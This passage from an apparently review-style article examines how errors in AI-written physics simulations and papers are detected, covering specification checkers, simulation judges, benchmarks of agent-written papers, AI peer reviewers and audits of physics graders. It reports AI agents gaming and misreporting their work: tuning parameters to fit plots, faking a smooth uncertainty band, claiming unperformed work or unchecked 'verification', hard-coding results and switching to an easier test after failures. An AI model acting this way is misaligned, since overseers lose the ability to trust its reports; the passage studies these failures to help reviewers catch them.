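To confirm that the specification was the cause, Song and colleagues corrected GPT-5.4's specifications in stages and repeated the repair. With no corrections, the files scored 0.778 with the checker's list and 0.815 with a self-check. After a third of the errors were fixed, both scored 0.818. After Song and colleagues fixed all the errors they could, the files scored 0.864 with the checker's list and 0.826 with a self-check. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna followed the same pattern. With a good specification, repair therefore works better with the checker's list than with a self-check. The comparison slightly favors the checker because the same program produced the feedback and the score.

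A model that reads requests accurately on average can still have this problem, because one misread coefficient is enough to make a correct line of code wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications of the seven models, yet only GPT-6 Luna lost more from the checker's feedback.

Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Song and colleagues found that 34 of their 220 reference files had the wrong sign on a reaction term, so that a substance was produced where the request said it should decay, or the reverse. A model that got the sign right would have lost credit until the team corrected the files and recalculated the results.

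### What the checker can say about a parameter

In the diffusion example, the right value of D is 10⁻⁹ m²/s and the agent enters 10⁻⁵. Whether the checker catches this depends on what the specification contains.

| D in the specification | D in the file | Checker's result | Is the file right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | Violated | No |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | Satisfied | No |
| Left open | 10⁻⁵ | No check | No |
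| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000, with lengths in micrometres | Violated | Yes |

The checker catches the slip only in the first row, where the specification has the right value and the file departs from it.

In the second row, the user or the model has put the wrong value into the specification. Song and colleagues store each coefficient as a bare number or a formula, without a unit. If the request gives D as 10⁻⁵ cm²/s and a model copies only the 10⁻⁵, the specification and the file can match even though both are wrong. The result could be worse if the model correctly converts the value to 10⁻⁹ m²/s in the file. The checker would then flag 10⁻⁹ as an error and list 10⁻⁵ as the expected value, and the model might "repair" a correct simulation by making D 10,000 times too large.

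In the third row, the user lets the agent choose D, as in the original problem. Song and colleagues told the models not to invent values that the request didn't give, so the specification would leave D blank and the checker would have nothing to compare. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the same gap as in PRBench, since the method is least useful when the agent has to look up its own inputs.

The last row is a false alarm. A diffusion coefficient of 10⁻⁹ m²/s equals 1,000 square micrometres per second, and measuring a 10-micrometre layer in micrometres is reasonable. The checker compares the numbers as written, so it would flag both the coefficient and the thickness. A version that stored units could convert the values before comparing them.

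One request in MooseBench describes a substance spreading through a square metre with a diffusion coefficient of 0.1 m²/s, about 10,000 times the usual figure for a gas. This is harmless in a test of whether a model follows instructions, but a file would pass with that value and fail with a realistic one. Detecting an unphysical request requires an outside source, such as a reference range.

The checker also treats large and small errors alike, marking a coefficient as violated whether it is wrong by 1% or by a factor of 10,000. In the overall score, any wrong value has a weight of 0.7, while a missing time derivative has a weight of 4. Song and colleagues chose these weights to reflect how much each kind of error typically matters. The list of expected and actual values is more useful to a reviewer than the score, because it shows the size of each error.

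### Checking the mathematics

Yang's Judge Agent, which cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5%, looks for different problems. Yang calls a problem "simulable" if it meets four conditions:

- a finite specification can describe it completely
- it has exactly one solution, which changes only slightly when the inputs change slightly
- some numerical method gets closer to that solution as the grid becomes finer
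- a program can calculate an upper limit on the remaining error

The specification states the region, the equations with their parameters, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantities to report and the accuracy required. Before the simulation runs, the Judge checks that the dimensions match, that the boundary and starting conditions are compatible, that the problem has a stable solution, that the agent has classified it correctly, and that the computer can handle it. After the run, the Judge tests the output for conservation, symmetry and impossible values.

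Most of the Judge's benefit comes from the checks it makes before the simulation runs. Without the Judge, 56 of 134 cases gave a wrong answer with no warning. The checks before the run caught 48 of these, and the checks afterwards caught six more. The remaining two were at points where a system can go more than one way, as when a column may buckle to either side.

Yang also removed the checks one at a time. The full system solved 64 of the 72 problems from outside scientists. It solved 60 without the check on dimensions and 50 without the check for a stable solution. Dimensional analysis therefore helped, but less than the stability check, which catches unsuitable mathematics and numerical methods. In a simulation of burning methane, for example, the Judge rejected a time-stepping method that can't handle reactions whose speeds differ by a factor of ten billion.

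To test the language model that writes the specification, Yang gave it 20 vague or incomplete requests. One was "k = 0.1, solve diffusion", which didn't specify whether k was a conductivity or a reaction rate. The model wrote incorrect equations for four of the 20. Yang says in one place that the Judge caught all four, through mismatched dimensions or unphysical parameters, and in another that it caught 75%. Four cases are too few to show much about how well the Judge would catch a bad parameter.

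Yang also discloses a conflict of interest, because he is the sole author and founded the company that develops the system. An independent coordinator collected the 72 problems, and the scientists who submitted them judged the answers, so that part of the evidence is more convincing than the rest.

### Checking a finished run

AutoMOOSE, which also writes MOOSE files, tests the results after the simulation finishes. Manna and colleagues used it to simulate an iron-chromium alloy that separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions at 500 °C. Total chromium must stay constant, and it drifted by about six parts per million, within the limit of ten. The energy fell, as it should. The lowest and highest chromium concentrations were 23.9% and 82.6%, compared with expected values of 23.6% and 82.3%.

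Together these tests are good evidence that the equations and the energy function are right. They say almost nothing about the mobility M, which sets how fast the atoms move. The model's equation is:

∂c/∂t = ∇ · (M∇w)

Here c is the concentration of chromium and w is the chemical potential, which drives the separation. If M is 1,000 times too large everywhere, the alloy goes through the same stages 1,000 times faster. Chromium is still conserved, the energy still falls, and the final concentrations are the same. The practical reason for studying this alloy is to learn how long the steel takes to become brittle, and a run with the wrong M could pass all three tests and still get that time badly wrong.

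The tests for grain growth in copper have the same weakness. In theory, the number of grains N follows

1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where N₀ is the starting number, t is the time and k is a rate that depends on temperature. AutoMOOSE checks that a plot of 1/N against time is close to a straight line and slopes upward. It doesn't check how steep the line is. A second test compares the rates at several temperatures to recover the activation energy, but if every rate is too large by the same factor, the factor cancels.

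Comparing the file with the requested values would catch either error before the run, provided the requested mobility was right. A comparison with copper's properties could also have found the placeholder constants in AutoMOOSE's own benchmark before the four affected tasks ran, each on its own computer for up to 12 hours. Manna and colleagues have released AutoMOOSE's code under an open licence, so other researchers could add this step.

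Manna and colleagues' AutoMOOSE has one safeguard for its inputs. The equations need coefficients that nobody can measure directly, so the user enters measurable properties and the program converts them with fixed formulas. One coefficient is 6σ/w, where σ is the energy of a boundary between grains and w is the boundary's width in the model. For copper, σ is 0.708 joules per square metre and w is 14 nanometres, which gives about 3 × 10⁸ joules per cubic metre. Few reviewers would know whether that coefficient was reasonable, but they could look up the boundary energy used to calculate it.

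## How have AI-written physics papers been rated?

Most of the tests described so far grade a single answer, input file or run, but a reviewer usually gets a whole paper, in which one wrong number may appear among dozens of right ones. Some researchers have asked experts to score AI-written papers, others have checked each paper against a list of conditions, and one physicist supervised the work himself and went through it line by line.

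### One score for a whole paper

*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) presented Denario, a system of AI agents with separate modules for proposing an idea, searching the literature, planning the method, running the analysis, writing the paper and reviewing it. The team published thirteen of Denario's papers, on subjects including black holes and fruit bats. Domain experts gave the papers numerical scores and wrote referee-style comments.

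Scores are easy to compare, but a single score combines judgments of the idea, the method, the numbers and the writing. One of the thirteen papers is about the movement of water confined by graphene surfaces, which researchers often describe with a diffusion coefficient. If a paper on this subject ranked the surfaces correctly but made every coefficient ten times too large, one expert might give it 7 out of 10, because an error that affects every surface equally doesn't change the ranking. Another might give it 3, because nobody could use the coefficients in later calculations. Both scores are defensible, but their average of 5 wouldn't reflect either expert's opinion.

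A score also doesn't show what the expert checked. Someone who reads only the PDF may notice a strange conclusion or a missing comparison, but the wrong diffusion coefficient D for the 10-micrometre layer of water is in the code and might not appear in the text. Written comments are more useful than a score if they state which inputs the expert looked up.

### Fifteen open problems and three conditions

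*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a list of conditions instead of an overall score. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed fifteen problems, all unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The problems cover quantum computing, plasma physics, materials science and related fields. One is to find where a theory of energy transfer between crossed laser beams in a magnetized plasma stops agreeing with detailed particle simulations.

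Nine AI agents attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions, so it could not fail because of a hidden requirement. It also had internet access, no time limit and up to five rounds in which to review and improve its work. Each paper had to meet three conditions:

- integrity: the paper describes honestly what the agent did, and its numbers match the logs
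- completeness: the agent has supplied all the required sections, code and records
- sufficiency: the results reach the standard that the scientist set

Each condition consists of specific items that pass or fail. An LLM judge (a language model that grades other AI systems' work) marked every item four times, and an item passed if it got at least three passes. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents. For each condition, a paper's result is the fraction

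p = items passed / items on the list

Strict grading requires p = 1, so a paper that fails a single item fails the condition. A milder version requires p to be at least 0.9. In a follow-up study, *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) counted 2,376 integrity items across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper. Under the milder rule, a paper with 18 items can fail one and still pass (17/18 is 94%), but not two (16/18 is 89%). The rule weights every item equally, so a wrong central result counts no more than a minor omission.

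The table gives the number of papers that met each condition under strict grading, followed by the number at 90%.

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (15 papers) | 11, 13 | 1, 8 | 0, 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (15) | 6, 9 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (15) | 4, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (15) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| The other five agents (75) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

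No paper met all three conditions under strict grading, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity.

Record-keeping explains part of this result. The judge found that 128 papers had inadequate files or records, such as a dated plan or a training log, and one such gap is enough to fail a paper. It found that 83 papers missed the scientist's scientific targets and the other 52 did not. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of its integrity items and 84% of its other items, but only one of its papers was complete and none was sufficient.

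The integrity failures are harder to attribute to poor record-keeping. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Only two papers presented hard-coded numbers, typed directly into a program, as calculated results.

### Inputs, units and scale

Lee and colleagues have no failure category specifically for wrong physical inputs. A paper that gave the same wrong diffusion coefficient in its text and code could pass on integrity. It would fail on sufficiency only if that value violated an item on the scientist's list.

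The scientists did consider units while preparing the lists. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first drafts, and the scientists made 112 edits. In the laser problem, one item was whether the paper identified exactly where the theory breaks down. Its sample answer gave the magnetic field in megagauss but gave no units for an angle and the electron density, so the scientist added degrees and "per cubic centimetre". Other edits to the same problem added warnings that too coarse a grid creates artifacts and that too small a simulated region lets noise obscure the signal.

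One of the published logs contains an error of scale. Claude Opus 4.8 had to adapt an algorithm for simulating quantum systems to work on chips where only neighbouring qubits interact. It accepted a reference calculation because refining it changed the result by less than one part in a trillion and energy stayed constant. Later in the run, it described those checks as "both blind to a constant coefficient error". The faulty diffusion run passes its convergence and conservation checks for the same reason. Lee and colleagues confirm that Claude found and repaired the bad comparison in the quantum run.

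Agents often accepted results on too little evidence. Lee and colleagues had an AI model look for problems in the logs of 64 runs, and three people checked its findings. In 58 runs, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it recognized a shortfall but reported it or worked around it instead of fixing it.

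### Real numbers in the wrong place

When an AI-written paper contains a number that its logs don't support, the agent may have invented it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by taking 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and looking for each one in the agent's files. They left out whole numbers, which are mostly counts and dates, and numbers with only one significant digit.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
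|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value is in the files but belongs to something else | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the wrong source. The sample had a higher proportion of easily traced numbers than a typical paper. After correcting for that, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at about four in five.

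One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method (fidelity measures how closely one quantum state matches another), but that value came from a run of the baseline the method was supposed to improve on. Another paper reported that its method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry in the logs was a running time of 1.57 seconds. In a third case, a standard deviation was reported as an average error.

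Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier literature, and agents seem to have worked out others while writing and never saved them, so the six were not necessarily made up.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that does this search without a language model. It first collects every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper. It then compares the words around the number with the words that label each value. If C is the set of words in the paper and E is the set of words in the label, including the file path, the score is

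s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The first factor in the denominator counts the words in either set, which penalizes long labels that overlap with everything. Finally, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for 0.4583. The program certifies the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

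The words matter because result files contain so many numbers that a search for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported values. The full program certified 85 of the labelled numbers, of which 78 were traceable. It left most numbers uncertified, but more than half of those were also traceable, so a failure to certify a number is not evidence of misconduct.

On a larger set of 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8% to 17% from each of the other agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable each agent's numbers are, but that can't fully explain it. They estimate that the program certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, so it could not certify 76% of a paper's numbers even if all of them were traceable. The program must find sources more easily in the two OpenAI agents'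 files, perhaps because the labels are clearer.

The study has a more basic limit for parameter errors, because tracing a result to the run that produced it doesn't test whether the run had the right inputs. The study labels chosen parameters "not a claim", so D wouldn't be counted. The faulty run's answer of 99.95% would count as traceable, because the output file contains that value.

### A physicist supervises Claude

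*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, describes a much closer inspection of a single paper. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, spent two weeks in December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. The standard approximations fail at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the calculation was meant to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave only written instructions and never edited a file himself.

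By the end of the third day, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots that matched his expectations. When he read it closely and questioned a term containing ln(3) that looked wrong, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Looking further, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the cause of the disagreement.

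After several days of corrections, Claude stopped finding mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look for them, but one of its best-looking plots was wrong. Schwartz had asked for a band showing three standard kinds of uncertainty. Claude left out one kind because its effect seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

The most serious error was in the theory. The whole paper depended on a factorization formula, which breaks a difficult calculation into simpler parts. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm the error. Once he told Claude which part to rederive, it corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

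He found other errors with the usual cross-checks of his field, such as whether the formulas reduce to known results in simpler cases. Each check revealed bugs, but he had to tell Claude which checks to run. When he asked for a comparison with the simpler cases, Claude produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms, and none could resolve a leftover log(4π).

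The corrected plot looks similar to the faked one. A reviewer who judged the paper by its plots would have rated the two versions about the same, although only one came from a sound calculation.

Schwartz considers the finished paper a valuable contribution. He estimates that it took 50 to 60 hours of supervision and would have taken him three to five months without AI. He rated Claude at the level of a second-year graduate student. This is one expert's account of one project, and the model is now a year old, so we can't infer much from it about how often newer models adjust numbers in this way. The account still shows what such adjustments look like and how much work it can take to find them.

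### Four ways a wrong number gets into a paper

These cases suggest that a wrong number can come from an honest mistake, an unjustified default, a value tuned to fit, or a number that nobody computed. The table applies these four categories to the diffusion example.

| Origin | What the agent does | What the code and logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Honest slip | Finds 10⁻⁵ cm²/s and types 10⁻⁵ m²/s | A note or search result with the right value and unit, then a line of code with the wrong one |
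| Default never justified | Uses a typical value for a gas, or keeps one from a template | The value is in the first version of the file, with no source, search or calculation behind it |
| Value tuned to fit | Changes D until the result matches a target | Several runs with different values of D, each after a comparison with the target, and only the last value in the paper |
| Number never computed | Writes "99.95%" without a run that produced it | No successful run before the number appears, or a typed constant in the plotting script |

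The final code may not show which of the first three origins applies, because all three can leave the same line setting D to 10⁻⁵. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs dated logs and earlier versions of the files.

Slips are usually the easiest to confirm. In Schwartz's project, Claude's first comparisons with a particle simulation were off by factors of 2, and it had trouble with the width of its histogram bars. Nothing in his account suggests that these mistakes served a purpose. An unjustified default leaves less evidence, because the reviewer is looking for a source that doesn't exist. Claude kept returning to textbook conventions even after Schwartz made it write down the different ones his calculation used. The placeholder constants that made AutoMOOSE's copper simulations fail were also unjustified defaults.

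Tuning is harder to spot because it makes the result look better. Suppose an experiment finds that 65% of the substance reaches the far face of the layer. The agent has the right D but uses a reaction rate k of 100 per second when the true value is 10. Its first run gives 8.5%. If it makes D ten times larger, the run gives 65%, matching the experiment. The two errors cancel because this percentage depends on k and D only through their ratio, so the match is no evidence that either value is right. The crossing time would reveal the problem, since a molecule takes about 0.005 seconds to cross the layer with the tuned D instead of 0.05.

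Fitting an unknown parameter to data is normal science if the paper reports the fit and then tests the fitted value on other data. Correcting a mistake can also look like tuning, since both often follow a disappointing plot. The reviewer should look in the log for a reason, such as a source or a unit conversion, that would justify the new value even if the plot had been fine. The scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues wrote some of these safeguards into their lists. In one quantum computing problem, the agent had to calculate its reference values separately from the simulation and could not change them after seeing the results.

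An agent can also change the test instead of the value. In the laser problem, Claude Opus 4.8 planned to check its scaled-down simulations against published results, allowing a discrepancy of at most 0.30. Two of the four comparisons failed, the worst with a discrepancy of 0.81. The agent then argued in the paper that a different comparison was correct, and three of the four points passed it. Its physical argument, that a shorter region changes the result, may be right, and the paper disclosed the original failure. But the new test is weaker evidence because the agent chose it after seeing the results.

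The best way to check whether the agent computed a number is to delete the output files and run the code again. If the number doesn't come back, no working calculation in the submission supports it. A reviewer can also change an input and see whether the number changes. In the faulty diffusion run, doubling k from 100 to 200 changes the share from 99.95% to 99.90%, while a hard-coded number would stay the same. The difference would be invisible on most plots, so the reviewer has to compare the digits. Changing an input would also have exposed the plotting scripts in PRBench that drew curves from preset constants.

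A misattributed result, such as the fidelity of 0.9992, differs because a run did produce the number. It is most likely a copying error, but a reviewer who finds several should check whether they all favor the paper's argument. Copying errors should hurt the argument about as often as they help it, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation if every swapped number makes the new method look better.

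The records often can't settle the question. Most of the papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark lacked adequate files or records, including the dated plans and lists of failed attempts that would show the order of events. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, since Schwartz found that Claude would report a result as "verified" without having checked it. Without the records, a reviewer can still report that a number is wrong or has no source, but should not call it fabricated.

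## How reliable are the human and AI reviewers who look for these errors?

A reviewer can miss a real error or report a false one. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. A reviewer who flags every number in a paper has perfect recall but doesn't help readers tell which numbers are wrong.

A reviewer's precision, the share of their flags that are correct, depends on how common the error is as well as on the reviewer's skill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulations use the wrong diffusion coefficient, and a reviewer catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the 900 correct ones. The reviewer then makes 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the error, the same reviewer would make 9 correct flags and 99 false ones.

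### Forty-five scientists judge the reviewers

Researchers have often tested AI reviewers by checking whether they recommend the same papers as human reviewers. But human recommendations are inconsistent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers the other had accepted.

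Kim and colleagues therefore assessed individual criticisms. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the original human reviews are public. Three AI agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same early versions of the papers. The agents could open the supplementary files and any code, and could raise up to five criticisms per paper.

Forty-five scientists from the papers' fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms made by human and AI reviewers. They decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with any significance. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

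| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong roughly twice as often as the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is too large to attribute to chance.

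The ratings are uncertain too. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but most criticisms were correct, so even two careless raters would have agreed often. They agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

Any one reviewer, human or AI, probably leaves out most of what another would raise. Nobody has a full list of the errors in these papers, so the study can't measure recall directly, but the overlap between reviews gives some idea of it. Only 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a match in another human's review of the same paper. A single AI reviewer matched 27% of a human's criticisms, and the three AI reviewers together matched 46%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct.

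A second AI reviewer adds less than a second human reviewer. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. Models that share a gap in their knowledge are likely to overlook the same wrong input. This is also a concern for benchmarks that rely on an LLM judge, such as Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

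### Typical faults of AI reviewers

The scientists' comments described 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was not knowing what is normal in a field. In a paper on farming and biodiversity, Claude Opus 4.5 called the statistical models weak because their R² (the share of variation that a model explains) ranged from 0.05 to 0.36. The expert replied that for ecology an "R² of 0.36 is impressive!" This doesn't answer the objection to the models at 0.05, but it shows that the AI read the number correctly and judged it by another field's standard. A reviewer who compares a diffusion coefficient with values for the wrong material makes a similar mistake.

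AI reviewers also said things were missing from papers that contained them. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The study included a calibration procedure for this bias, with its own equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the volume of material. When an agent has read more than it can hold in memory, it summarizes the material and loses details.

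The AI agents were better than most humans at reading code. In a paper on quantum wavefunctions, GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the published program and found that a reader couldn't tell which of two versions the researchers had run. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. Reading code gives the agents an advantage in finding parameter errors, since the value used in the simulation may appear only there.

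These models date from late 2025, but newer ones are not necessarily better reviewers. Kim and colleagues turned the study into an automated benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% but made only 27% of the criticisms that experts had endorsed in the human reviews. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from 5 criticisms to 15, GPT-5.4 made 42% of them with no loss of precision, so the limit had partly caused the low recall.

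### How a paper can mislead its reviewer

*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026, *Science News*) reported that AI reviewers' feedback lacks diversity and that their scores can be boosted. Kim and colleagues' overlap figures support the first point. The second is a problem for anyone who uses an AI reviewer's score as a grade, because an agent that can revise its paper to raise the score may do so without improving the physics.

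A paper can also mislead a reviewer without any tricks. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (Markhasin, 2025) describes giving AI models a chemistry paper with simple instructions to review it. A model might notice flaws in the improvised apparatus, then conclude that the experiment had worked because the paper reported a good result. In the diffusion example, this would mean accepting D because the curves look sensible.

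People who know that the work comes from an AI may err in the other direction. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students to accept or reject GPT-5.1's solutions to four physics problems. Two solutions were right and two were wrong, and the students could not use AI.

The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the counts are clear. Most of the false rejections came from a single problem on electricity and magnetism, so the difference might disappear with other problems. Performance was worse among students who used AI more often and, less clearly, among those who were more confident that they could spot its mistakes.

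The survey provides little evidence about parameter errors because its problems were multiple-choice questions about concepts, and each solution came with only a short explanation. The students also knew to look for mistakes. A reviewer with a 20-page paper and a thousand lines of code has far more to check and may not suspect an error.

### Planting an error to see who finds it

A more direct way to measure recall is to alter an input in a sound paper and see whether the reviewer notices. The tester knows exactly what is wrong, so they don't have to guess how many errors the reviewer missed.

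A program can easily check whether a reviewer found the planted error, but false alarms are harder to score. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that the original paper may already have contained mistakes. A program can't easily distinguish a genuine error that nobody planted from a correct step flagged by mistake, because neither matches the planted error, so an expert has to look at the remaining flags.

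In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a set of 91 naturally occurring errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors (recall), and 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error (precision). Some of the other flags may have pointed to real errors that were not on the list.

The share of errors that AI reviewers find has since risen sharply, at least in economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and five in six by February 2026. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99%.

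That figure is for papers with one error each, and recall fell when a paper contained several. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers still needed a human reviewer. The result may not carry over to physics, because the economics benchmark uses a fixed list of error types, and checking a regression against its data is different from knowing how fast a molecule diffuses in water.

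### Why a changed constant is harder to find than a broken equation

A planted error is harder to find the more thoroughly the tester hides it. In a correct paper on the diffusion example, D is 10⁻⁹ m²/s and 8.5% of the substance reaches the far face. A tester could alter the paper in at least four ways.

| What the tester changes | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| The sign of the reaction term in the equation | Compare the equation with its derivation |
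| D in the code only | Compare the code with the text |
| D in the code and the text, but not the results | Recalculate the share and get 99.95%, not 8.5% |
| D everywhere, with new results and conclusions | Look up D for water |

A broken equation usually contradicts something else in the paper, such as its derivation, but a wrong value of D contradicts nothing once the tester has updated everything that depends on it.

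Abram similarly notes that a reviewer can catch a randomly flipped sign using algebra, without understanding the physics. He recommends testing reviewers with errors that are consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside the range where it holds. The last row of the table is the equivalent for a parameter, and only that row tests whether the reviewer knows or looks up the right value. A test that changes D in only one place would make reviewers look better at finding parameter errors than they are.

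The tester can also multiply D by 2, 10, 100 and 10,000 in different copies to find how large an error has to be before a reviewer notices it. Abram favours tests with adjustable difficulty because they show where a system starts to fail. But a small enough change isn't an error. Doubling D might just describe a smaller molecule, so the tester has to confirm that the new value is wrong for this substance and that it changes the answer.

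The instructions also matter. Abram notes that a reviewer asked to "find the error in this paper" knows there is one, while a reviewer asked to "review this paper" must decide whether anything is wrong. The second task is harder and more realistic. A good test should include papers with no inserted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who reports an error in every paper would get a perfect score.

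### Judging the scale of a claim before its details

To keep the AI reviewer from being too trusting, Markhasin used a very long prompt that sets out an expert's method step by step. It includes an instruction to judge whether the scale of the claimed result is plausible before checking the figures.

Markhasin developed the prompt using a paper that claimed a cheap way to enrich water in oxygen-17, a rare form of oxygen, by slow evaporation followed by distillation. He first thought this was too good to be true, then worked out why. Enriched water is expensive, the methods were ordinary, and the paper described no innovation that would explain the reported success. Basic chemistry suggests that such simple equipment can barely separate the different forms of water, and the paper included no calculation to show otherwise. He turned these points into questions that a model can apply to any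 chemistry paper.

The model then makes its own estimate. It chooses a physical model of the process, collects the parameters from the paper, looks up standard constants and compares its result with the claim. If a dimension is missing, the model tries to infer it from the photographs, for instance by using a one-litre flask to judge the size of the equipment next to it.

All the models Markhasin tried with this prompt concluded that the central claim was doubtful. Some also noticed a problem of scale that he had missed. The paper listed boiling points for its samples, but the boiling points of the three forms of water span only about 0.2 °C. The researchers said altitude had lowered the boiling point of their tap water by 10 to 15 times that much, but they did not report the air pressure.

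This is weak evidence that the prompt works, since Markhasin developed and tested it on the same paper, which he knew to be flawed. We don't know what results it would give on a sound paper. He deliberately made it too critical, arguing that an expert can dismiss a false alarm more easily than find an error the prompt missed. His argument is reasonable when one expert is reading one paper.

Checking the scale of a claim also catches an error only if the error makes the claim surprising. Nobody would be surprised to read that 99.95% of a substance crosses a layer of water a hundredth of a millimetre thick.

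### When the answer key is wrong

Graders who mark against a reference answer can raise many false alarms. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, re-examined six physics benchmarks on which AI models had scored poorly (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). They had physicists review problems from their own subfields and decide whether the models were at fault.

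The physicists first asked whether the problem was clear and the reference answer correct. If not, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise they checked the model's answer, accepting any equivalent expression or any convention the problem allowed. They recorded a grader error if the answer was right and a model error if it was wrong.

Three of the benchmarks use problems from public sources such as textbooks and exams. The physicists audited 152 cases from these benchmarks that the graders had marked wrong. In 148 of them (97%), the error was in the grading or the benchmark. The other four were model errors.

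One problem in the PHYBench benchmark asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Both equal about 0.136P, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. Ansari and colleagues had dropped 13 of the 100 questions as flawed, but even if the model had failed all 13, removing them would have raised its score only to about 30%, so most of the improvement must have come from better grading.

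The results for some other benchmarks are harder to interpret. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, the score rose from 47% to 79%, but the team had dropped 86 of the 202 questions. If the 116 remaining questions included all the ones the model originally answered correctly, its score would have risen to 82% without any new correct answers. Removing questions could therefore account for the whole increase.

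The audit was also one-sided. For four of the six benchmarks, including the three from public sources, the physicists looked only at questions where the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. On those questions, they could find correct answers it had rejected but not wrong answers it had accepted. The 97% figure applies to this selected group and is not the error rate of physics graders in general.

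Some of the benchmark errors arose because problems left out conventions or conditions. A model that then makes a reasonable assumption different from the answer key's can look as if it has used the wrong parameter. On two of the benchmarks, the physicists repaired problems where they could, for example by adding a boundary condition or stating which convention the answer should use. They had to repair 29 of the 50 problems in the benchmark on the theory of solids and liquids. Chandra and colleagues' rechecks showed that experts also make plain mistakes.

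### Did AI find 872 major errors in astrophysics?

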